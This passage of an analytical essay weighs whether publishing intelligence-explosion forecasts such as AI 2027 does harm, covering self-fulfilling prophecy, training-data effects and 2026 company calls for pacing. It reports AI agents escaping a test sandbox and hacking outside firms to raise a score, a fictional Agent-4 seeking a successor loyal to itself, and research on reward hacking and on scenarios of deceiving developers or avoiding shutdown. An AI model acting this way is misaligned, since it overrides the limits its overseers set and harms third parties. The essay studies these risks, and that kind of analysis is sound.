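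He told Patel that he used to share the traditional view among AI safety researchers that anyone building AGI should keep their research secret. The plan was for a responsible developer to build it first, then stop and use its lead to make the system safe, and publishing would shorten that lead. By 2025 he no longer expected the leading company to use even a three- or six-month lead this way, because many people at the companies did not think they would need to slow down. If the lead will not be used to make the system safe, there is much less reason to protect it through secrecy.

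He also expected secrecy to leave the technical problem to perhaps ten alignment experts inside whichever company was ahead. He wanted closer to 100 or 500, spread across companies and non-profits and checking one another's work, with academics joining once they took superintelligence seriously. He was talking mainly about what companies should disclose, but the reasoning extends to forecasts, since academics won't join unless somebody convinces them there is a problem.

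These benefits are real, and they make the argument that openness does more good than harm the best of the four. But Kokotajlo called the benefits "incredibly worth it" without estimating either the benefits or the harms, and small changes in the estimates can reverse the answer. Suppose that the chance of catastrophe is 40% if the race continues and 20% if governments slow it down, and that publishing a scenario makes a slowdown 1 percentage point more likely. Publishing then reduces the risk by 0.2 percentage points. If it also intensifies the race enough to add 0.3 points to the risk, it does more harm than good. Neither side can replace these hypothetical numbers with measurements, because effects of this size are far too small to detect.

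Kokotajlo hoped that publishing a scenario would prompt other people to publish competing ones, partly so that readers would see a tree of possible futures instead of one story. This mostly did not happen. About 15 people entered the team's contest, and he told Sun that most of the entries were of very low quality.

### Can a forecast help to bring itself about?

Earlier publicity rules out further harm from a new publication only if the new publication is like the old ones. *AI 2027* was a story, which can affect readers in ways that an equation cannot.

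Vivid writing can make a forecast seem more certain than its authors think it is. Alexander wrote the scenario's most exciting passages, but he told Patel that he saw only about a 20% chance of things moving as fast as it describes. Reading about Agent-4 month by month makes that pace seem more likely. Kokotajlo accepted that this exact scenario was extremely unlikely, since each added detail makes a story less likely, but he thought reality would broadly resemble it.

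Saffron Huang, who studies the effects of AI on society at Anthropic, made the most prominent version of this complaint shortly after publication. In Reboot's *The Future is Constructed, Not Predicted*, she argues that forecasters are part of the world they forecast, so a famous prediction changes what happens. She thinks *AI 2027* obscures people's chances to act and uses its authors' credentials and research to make frightening outcomes look inevitable. A friend of hers who worked in AI safety had found the scenario depressing and discouraging.

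Huang's account suggests two ways the forecast could come true. People who might have prevented the outcome could become fatalistic and give up, or hype could attract the money that brings it about. She compares AI to venture capital, where investors put a fortune into a company because of the hype around it, and the company wins because of that money. Her interviewer adds an example from national security. Officials who assume that a rival wants to escalate interpret everything it does as escalation and respond accordingly, which makes the rival escalate.

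A forecast can fulfil itself only where the outcome depends on what people believe. Opinions of *AI 2027* don't affect how quickly research gets harder, so they can't change whether the software loop is strong enough to explode. But they can affect whether countries race. Suppose two countries would each prefer to hold back if the other did, but will race if they think the other is more likely than not to race. If both put that chance at 45%, they hold back. If a convincing story about an arms race raises it to 55%, they race, and the story appears to have predicted the race it caused. However, a government that believes the winner will lose control of its AI has less to fear from coming second, so it may hold back even if it thinks its rival will probably race. *AI 2027* could push governments either way, because it tells them both to expect a race and that winning it could kill them.

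Kokotajlo replied to Huang on Twitter. By her account, he said the team did not want to create a self-fulfilling prophecy and did not expect to influence events that much. The team planned to publish a positive vision and recommendations later, which would make more sense once people understood where the world was heading by default. He also thought there were "no adults in the room", so a broad public conversation was better than getting a few powerful people to use their influence behind the scenes.

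Huang thought he probably underrated his influence, and asked why the team hadn't waited and published the forecast and the recommendations together. The team's recommended scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, came out 15 months after *AI 2027*. The original story had a superhuman coder arriving in 23 months, so waiting would have used up about two-thirds of the warning time. That is a good reason not to wait for a finished plan, but it doesn't justify leaving the choices so hard to find. Huang and her interviewer wanted the team to mark the story's tipping points and explain what a company or government could have done differently at each one, which would have taken only weeks.

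She says that *AI 2027* is too much like science fiction to convince most people and not much use to people who already work on AI. If so, it can't have done much to shape the future, which weakens her criticism. Her interviewer, however, suspected that the story would be compelling to people who had not spent years reading about AI.

### Stories that AI systems read

A scenario about AI may also become training data for language models, which Good did not have to consider. Developers train these models on enormous amounts of internet text, including stories about AI systems that deceive people and take over, and the models learn to predict how such text continues. A model that then has to play the part of an AI assistant might draw on how AI behaves in that text.

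Alexander Turner, a researcher at DeepMind, set out this worry in *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI* and proposed experiments to test it. Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem* quotes him as calling the effect "pretty hypothetical", though he thinks the mechanism is probably real. He notes that several kinds of bad behaviour in today's models look suspiciously like what safety researchers had already described online. The researchers may instead have predicted this behaviour correctly.

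When Sun asked about this, Kokotajlo had much less patience with it than with the worry about investors. He compared an AI system that would take over because it had read about takeovers to a moon rocket with raccoons living in the machinery. In his analogy, people should take the raccoons out but still not get on the rocket.

The rocket analogy gives a good reason not to use a badly built AI system, but it doesn't settle whether stories about AI takeovers make a disaster more likely. Kokotajlo expects companies to cut corners and release badly built systems. If the stories make those systems somewhat more dangerous, the stories still do harm, even if the companies deserve most of the blame.

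His organisation, the AI Futures Project, gave a fuller answer. *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* argues that a model's behaviour depends more on post-training, the stage after it has read the internet. Developers then reward the answers they want and train the model to complete difficult tasks. Claude has presumably read a great deal about the Terminator but does not behave like him. The post also discusses an Anthropic experiment in which researchers trained Claude on fake documents saying that Claude constantly exploits flaws in how its tasks are scored. Claude became more likely to exploit such flaws, but even simple post-training removed most of the effect.

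Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test in *Alignment Pretraining*. They trained four versions of a fairly small language model from scratch. They trained one on ordinary internet text and another on the same text with most material about AI filtered out. For the other two, they added millions of artificial documents to the ordinary text, about 1% of the total. In one version's documents AI systems behaved badly, and in the other's they behaved well. They then gave each version thousands of scenarios with two possible actions, one of which was misaligned, such as deceiving its developers or avoiding shutdown.

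They had Claude write the questions from published material about AI safety, including *AI 2027*. In that story, Agent-4 wants its successor to be loyal to Agent-4 and not to the company, so one question asks the model what it would do if it were designing its own successor.

| What the model read | Misaligned choices, questions based on articles | Misaligned choices, questions based on textbooks |
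|---|---|---|
| Ordinary internet text | 45% | 40% |
| Text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus stories of AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus stories of AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

So what a model reads about AI does affect how it answers, but the stories of AI behaving badly had a surprisingly small effect. They added six points on the questions based on articles, where the artificial documents described situations like those in the test, and nothing on the textbook questions, which had no matching documents. A model choosing at random would score 50%, so the results of 45% and 51% may mean that the model had little idea what an AI assistant would do, rather than that it had learned to behave badly.

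The filtering result is more worrying for people who write about AI. But the filter removed general discussion of AI as well as stories about evil machines, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from removing the warnings.

These results contradict part of what the AI Futures Project said and support the rest. The effect of good stories survived post-training, at least in a small model. When instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, the version trained on them chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the version trained on ordinary text. But the version trained on bad stories also behaved better after post-training than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to train away. They also found that some other ways of adding bad stories left a lasting increase in misalignment.

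The project also called anything it wrote "a drop in the ocean", and the quantities support this. Tice and colleagues added about 5 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of bad stories in the main stage of training. If *AI 2027* and its supplements come to 100,000 tokens, it would take 50,000 documents of that length to match this. Articles and arguments about the scenario add to the total, but it would take a great many of them to close the gap. The argument that the harm is already done is fairly strong here, because every new model is trained on the old stories again, and stories like *2001: A Space Odyssey* will remain in circulation.

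The project allows for one exception. If the scenario proved very accurate, a future system might recognise itself in Agent-4 rather than R2-D2. One expert told the team that documents about a particular named model are more concerning than stories about AI in general.

In any case, companies can address the problem without writers keeping quiet, by leaving such stories out of the training data or, as the table suggests, adding better ones. The project had joked that self-fulfilling misalignment would be great news if real, because a developer would only need to give its AI a million stories about AI behaving well. Tice and colleagues used more than seven million and found that this more or less worked, with scores on tests of general ability falling by at most 4 percentage points. *Examples of self-fulfilling prophecies in AI alignment* mentions a $5,000 grant to Aaron Silverbook for about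 five thousand novels in which AI goes well.

### One optimist is enough

All these estimates of harm and benefit come from the person who wants to publish. Bostrom and colleagues show why this is a problem even if that person is honest, unselfish and no more biased than anybody else.

Suppose five people could each publish the same harmful thing. Each estimates the value of publishing it, with a random error that is as likely to be too high as too low. If the true value is −1 and the typical error (the standard deviation) is 1, each person has about a 16% chance of wrongly concluding that publication would do good. If any of them can publish alone, the chance that at least one does is 58%, rising to 82% with ten people. In effect, the most optimistic person decides, and that person is likely to be more optimistic in a larger group. Bostrom and colleagues call this the *unilateralist's curse*.

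They recommend that people in this position become more reluctant to act alone. Before publishing, each person should assume they are the most optimistic in the group and ask how good the idea would then seem, because only in that case does their decision matter. In one version of the model, where the values of projects vary about as much as people's errors in estimating them, a person who is the only one able to act should go ahead whenever they estimate the value to be above zero. If four people could act, each should wait for an estimate of at least 1.

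The model fits forecasts of an intelligence explosion in some ways. Kokotajlo thought dozens of people could have written *What 2026 looks like*. Any of them could have published it without permission, and nobody can withdraw a scenario once it is famous. But he thought the others had not written one because they were busy. The curse is a reason to defer to people who considered publishing and decided against it. If they never considered it, their silence is not evidence about whether publishing was a good idea.

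Review before publication can help, depending on how the reviewers decide. In the five-person example, a majority vote reduces the chance of publishing something harmful from 58% to about 3%. Requiring everyone to agree would reduce it further, but it creates the opposite problem, which Bostrom and colleagues also count as part of the curse. If publication would do as much good as it did harm in the first case, there is a 58% chance that at least one of the five will wrongly block it. Conjecture's rule that every member of a project must agree before the project becomes public has this drawback.

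More than 100 people commented on a draft of *AI 2027*, far more review than most forecasts get. But Kokotajlo described their role to Sun as helping to make the story more plausible. His team asked people in Washington, for instance, how they thought politics would turn out. He did not mention asking anyone to vote on whether to publish. A reviewer who corrects the date of a chip shortage makes the scenario more accurate and so more persuasive, which increases whatever benefit or harm comes from publishing it.

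Even a vote would have helped less than this, because the 3% figure is correct only if the five people make independent mistakes. People who comment on a friend's draft tend to know one another and to have read the same things. If they all make the same mistake, a hundred of them are no better than one, and the chance of error is again 16%. To lower it, the team would have needed votes from people who saw the risks differently, such as Huang or someone who had spent a career watching how defence officials respond to warnings.

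## What followed publication, and what it shows about the cost

Leaders of AI companies have been writing about automated AI research since at least 2023, so we can compare what they said before and after the scenarios came out.

### What the companies said, and when

The statements below are a selection. Four came before Aschenbrenner published "Situational Awareness" in June 2024:

- In February 2023, Altman wrote that an AGI able to speed up its own progress could bring major changes surprisingly quickly.
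- In July 2023, OpenAI announced a plan, quoted by Lermen, to build "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher" and scale it up with vast amounts of computing power.
- In December 2023, OpenAI warned in a draft safety framework that a model able to do AI research on its own could set off an intelligence explosion.
- In May 2024, Google DeepMind put the ability to speed up AI research on its list of dangerous capabilities to test for.

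Two came between then and the publication of *AI 2027* in April 2025:

- In October 2024, Anthropic added a threshold to its safety policy for models that could do all the work of an entry-level researcher at the company.
- In January 2025, Amodei argued that a country might turn a temporary lead in AI into a lasting one, because AI systems could eventually help make smarter ones.

The later statements are more definite:

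- In December 2025, OpenAI described recursive self-improvement as potentially dangerous if researchers don't share information about it, according to Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026).
- In March 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, predicted an AI research intern by late 2026 and a fully automated research system by 2028.
- In May 2026, Jack Clark, who had left OpenAI to co-found Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that AI research would need no humans by the end of 2028.
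- In September 2026, Pachocki strongly expected the current pace of progress to lead to recursive self-improvement, as Kumari (2026) reported in *OpenAI urges caution as AI development shows signs of self-improvement*.

OpenAI had written about an intelligence explosion before either scenario existed, so it can't have got the idea from them. If anything, Aschenbrenner and Kokotajlo got the idea from OpenAI. Aschenbrenner had been on the OpenAI team responsible for the automated alignment researcher, and Kokotajlo was working there when the company drafted its safety framework. Kokotajlo told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that he wrote *AI 2027* partly to "wake up the world" to what people at the companies already expected.

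It is harder to tell how strongly anyone believed these statements. A company may list a danger in its safety framework because its leaders expect it, or because a few worried employees insisted. Between 2023 and 2026 the statements went from calling something possible to giving it a 60% chance by a certain date. But the models also improved enormously in those years, so we can't tell from the order of events how much of the change was due to the models and how much to anything people read.

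Pachocki says he became convinced in the summer of 2023, when early results from a project called RLSlow suggested that OpenAI's models could learn to reason at length. He and a colleague, Szymon Sidor, stayed in the empty office that night, taking in the idea that they would live to see machines far more intelligent than people. The story appears in 华尔街见闻's *RSI真的来了！OpenAI首席科学家：我们已造出异星心智，全人类都要刹车了*, a Chinese account of an essay he published in September 2026. If he remembers correctly, an experiment persuaded him a year before "Situational Awareness". But he was writing three years later, after turning out to be largely right, and people in that position tend to remember having been sure. His belief was also about very intelligent machines, which is not quite a belief that AI would soon take over AI research.

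It is also unclear how the companies came to know. OpenAI's draft framework used Good's phrase "intelligence explosion", which safety researchers had spent decades popularising, so earlier publicity is probably part of the reason they knew. That makes "they already knew" a poor defence of publicity in general, though it may be a fair one for someone publishing in 2025.

People outside the companies seem to have become convinced later. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on neural networks, wrote on 3 October 2026 that the idea of an intelligence explosion was old but that many leading researchers had only recently come to think it could happen soon. His post is quoted in 董's *“AI教父”Hinton首篇RSI论文*, a Chinese article about a paper he had just co-written. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* reports interviews with 25 leading researchers, 20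 of whom called the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks, according to Lermen. Nobody seems to have asked the same people before the scenarios came out, so we don't know how many had changed their minds. But if Hinton is right, a persuasive forecast could still have influenced many experts.

### Who has cited a scenario

*AI 2027* drew about a million visitors to its website in the first few weeks, and Rodriguez and Cox say that millions have now read it, including JD Vance, the US vice president.

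Vance is the most important reader we know of. In May 2025 he told the columnist Ross Douthat that he had read it. Douthat asked whether the American government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause, and Americans might then be at the mercy of Chinese AI.

This is very close to the "But China!" that Kokotajlo had expected to hear from AI companies. But Vance did not say he got the idea from *AI 2027*, and he had already been thinking along these lines. In February 2025, two months before the scenario appeared, he told a summit in Paris that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future. The scenario doesn't seem to have caused or eased his worry about China. It may have made him take the possibility of losing control more seriously, but his answer to Douthat is too short to show whether it did.

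The clearest case of a scenario attracting money is Aschenbrenner's investment fund, which he named after his "Situational Awareness". Press reports in 2025 put its assets at more than $1.5 billion. Its investors were presumably persuaded by his forecast or by their confidence in him. The fund's effect on AI is less direct, because it has mostly bought shares in companies such as chip makers and electricity suppliers. A company receives nothing when the fund buys its shares from another investor, but if enough people buy them, the share price rises and the company can raise money more cheaply.

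On the side of caution, Yoshua Bengio, who shared computing's Turing Award with Hinton, recommended *AI 2027* when it came out. He said nobody has a crystal ball, but such scenarios can help people notice important questions. Seventeen months later, he and Hinton signed a paper calling on governments to prepare for an intelligence explosion. Bengio had been warning about AI since 2023, so he would probably have signed such a paper even without *AI 2027*.

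None of these cases settles whether the scenarios caused more haste or more caution. A longer list might not either, because the public record would contain more examples of caution even if the scenarios had encouraged both equally. People who want AI to slow down usually say so in public, to persuade others. A company that uses a frightening forecast to raise money does it in a pitch deck that only investors see, and a defence official who uses one to ask for a bigger budget may do it in a classified memo.

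### Why the companies began to talk about slowing down

In 2026 the companies themselves started warning about the feedback loop. If the scenarios had caused this, it would be the biggest benefit anyone could claim for them.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which Clark wrote with Marina Favaro and published on 4 June, is based on benchmarks and the company's own data. In one test, Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run faster. A skilled person takes four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. In May 2025, a month after *AI 2027* appeared, Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview was making it about 52 times as fast. (How large a speed-up is possible depends on how inefficient the code was to begin with, so training a real model would not get 52 times faster.)

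Favaro and Clark also tested whether Claude could decide what to try next. They took 129 moments when an Anthropic researcher had taken an unhelpful direction and asked the models what they would have done instead. A separate copy of Claude, which was shown how the work had turned out, rated Mythos Preview's suggestion above the researcher's 64% of the time. The best model in November 2025 had scored 51%. When the researcher had chosen well, however, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. These results suggest that Claude's judgement is improving, though people still choose better when they are on the right track.

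Favaro and Clark name neither *AI 2027* nor "Situational Awareness", but they thank Karnofsky, who had by then joined Anthropic, and the economist Anton Korinek for feedback. Both had thought harder than most people about how to present and model an intelligence explosion, so earlier writing probably had some influence on the piece through them. The piece has at least one precaution that resembles Karnofsky's. Its timeline of AI development gives "20XX?" as the date when Claude might start building its own successors, so readers don't come away with a specific year.

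They concluded that the world would benefit from having the option to slow down or pause. They expected that Anthropic would stop if companies could verify that all the other leading developers had stopped too. Fortune (2026) reported this as Anthropic urging an industry-wide pause. Leaving out the condition made the message sound more cautious than it was. Fortune also noted that the company, valued at almost $1 trillion, was preparing to sell shares to the public. Anthropic therefore had a financial reason to tell people how quickly its engineers were working, whether or not that was why it did so.

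On 21 July, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two outside companies, one of them the AI platform Hugging Face. The agents had been trying to improve their score on a cybersecurity test. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that Altman called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and said that AI development might have to be paced so that society had time to adapt.

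A week later, more than 1,200 employees of the leading companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", which Amodei and Pachocki both signed. They wanted the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI down if that ever became necessary, according to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026). MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026) quotes the central request, for an international effort to develop ways to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The statement is a single sentence, as Notebookcheck's *OpenAI and Anthropic staff ask Washington to slow AI down* points out, so the absence of any mention of *AI 2027* means nothing.

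OpenAI backed the statement as a company. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, reproduces the company's explanation that AI might one day speed up the development of new models so much that the world would need to pace it. The organisers may have started work on the statement before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, since they probably needed more than a week to collect that many signatures from competing companies. Anthropic had also published a warning almost seven weeks before the disclosure, so the attack can't explain why the companies started talking about a slowdown, though it may have added urgency.

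In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for changing his mind in September. The first was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly that summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. The second was the Hugging Face attack. He feared that a similar swarm of agents could take over the whole internet within 6 to 12 months. He also thought the 2023 proposals to pause AI had made little sense, because models then were too weak to teach anyone much about controlling dangerous ones. He compared studying them to experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology.

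By his own account, Amodei changed his mind because of measurements and an incident rather than a forecast. Pachocki gave a similar reason. Mowshowitz (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, summarises him as expecting recursive self-improvement within a few years because of OpenAI's internal results. These explanations fit the dates well, but they are also convenient, since a company leader who credited the scenarios would be admitting that outside critics, two of them former OpenAI employees, had seen the problem first. I still believe Amodei and Pachocki on the main point, because they had much better information about their own models than *AI 2027* contained.

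The companies were still drawing attention to recursive self-improvement while they asked for caution. Pachocki wrote that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to keep going at full speed for much longer, and hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become more common, according to Mint's *OpenAI chief scientist warns future AI could manipulate, bargain with or blackmail*. At about the same time, OpenAI announced that its AI agents were doing three days' work for every day worked by its human researchers, as Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*. An investor deciding whether recursive self-improvement is real would learn more from that figure than from any scenario. By late 2026, the companies were attracting so much attention to the idea themselves that another essay by an outside researcher could add little,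 which was much less true in April 2025.

### The models leave a clearer trace

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, the paper that Hinton and Bengio signed, was published on 28 September. Olson (2026), in *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself*, called the paper's authors some of AI's top minds. The 22 included Pachocki, Clark and Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer. The company employees signed in a personal capacity, according to InfoCom's Greek report on the paper, *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026).

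Chan and colleagues start from what the companies had measured, such as the share of Anthropic's research that AI completes with little supervision. To work out where this might lead, they use *r*, the ratio at the centre of the takeoff models. According to 董, they cite historical studies of three areas of AI research that put *r* at about 1.2 to 1.9. If AI took over all the research and *r* stayed in that range, progress could become ten times as fast within about a year and a half, so that a year's progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

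This is the best sign that earlier publications influenced the warnings of 2026, although it suggests that the influence came from the equations rather than the stories. Economists had used similar equations long before anyone applied them to AI, so Chan and colleagues might have found *r* without Davidson's help. But his work probably made theirs easier, since GovAI, which published a summary of their paper, had hosted his talk on takeoff speeds in 2023. A government would also find it hard to design the measures they recommend, including auditors inside the companies and compulsory reporting on automation, without some model of how the loop works.

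Amodei's next proposal, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published on 30 November, calls for a law with "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement". He wanted companies to wait before using a new model to improve the next one. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, he proposed that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic would voluntarily start with a 14-day wait and delay the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks.

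Ord's idea of a generation time shows why the length of the wait matters. Suppose each generation of AI is twice as capable as the last, and only the compulsory wait takes any time. A 90-day wait allows about four generations a year, which makes AI 16 times as capable. A 60-day wait allows six, which makes it 64 times as capable. A 14-day wait allows 26, which makes it about 67 million times as capable, so a wait that short would hardly limit progress. In practice, training takes months, and a 14-day wait would add little to that.

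The mathematician Olle Häggström was scathing about the offer. In Häggström (2026), *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, he supposes that Claude needs six more generations to reach a critical level of capability, in which case the 14-day waits would add up to 12 weeks. Amodei had called the wait a first small step and an experiment. He had moved towards the caution frame but kept the competition frame, since he still thought that pausing AI was neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might build it first.

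Ord had mentioned speed limits as a possible response to recursive self-improvement, but Amodei could have thought of them independently, as anyone worried about a process going too fast might.

### No second 2026

To measure the scenarios' effect, we would need to know what 2026 would have looked like if Aschenbrenner and Kokotajlo had published nothing. ChatGPT would still have hundreds of millions of users, METR would still be measuring rapid progress, and OpenAI's agents might still have attacked Hugging Face. Any of these could have persuaded a company to warn about recursive self-improvement or an investor to fund it.

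An accurate forecast makes the problem worse. Kokotajlo's team wrote about AI speeding up AI research because they could see it coming, and Anthropic wrote about it a year later because it had started to happen. The company's warning would therefore resemble the scenario even if nobody there had read it. Suppose there was a 90% chance of such warnings in 2026 if the scenarios had influenced the companies, and an 80% chance if they had not. Someone who began by thinking the two possibilities equally likely should, after seeing the warnings, put the chance that the scenarios had an influence at only 53%. (The percentages are invented, but any pair of similar numbers gives a similar result.)

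The timing also favours measured progress as the explanation. Anthropic published its warning 14 months after *AI 2027*, and only after its own figures had risen steeply. But a story could have a delayed effect. Someone who had read about Agent-4 sabotaging its makers might have taken the Hugging Face attack more seriously than someone who had never considered that AI systems might act against their instructions. In that case, the incident and the story would both have contributed to the reaction.

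Motives are just as hard to separate in the evidence of haste. Anthropic's shares rose by about 8% in early trading on the news of Amodei's November plan, according to Parekh. Investors may have been relieved that the delay was so short, or they may have concluded that a company needing a speed limit must have something very valuable. The second reaction would be an attention cost, but we can't tell from the share price which reaction it was.

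Better evidence may emerge later. A lawsuit made public emails that show what Altman was thinking before he founded OpenAI, and a future lawsuit may reveal whether anyone put *AI 2027* in a pitch deck. Researchers could also run an experiment now. They could give the scenario to a randomly chosen half of a group of officials or investors, give the other half a neutral text about AI, and later ask both halves whether they would support a treaty, a crash programme or neither. The answers would show which way the scenario tends to push readers, though not what effect it had in 2025.
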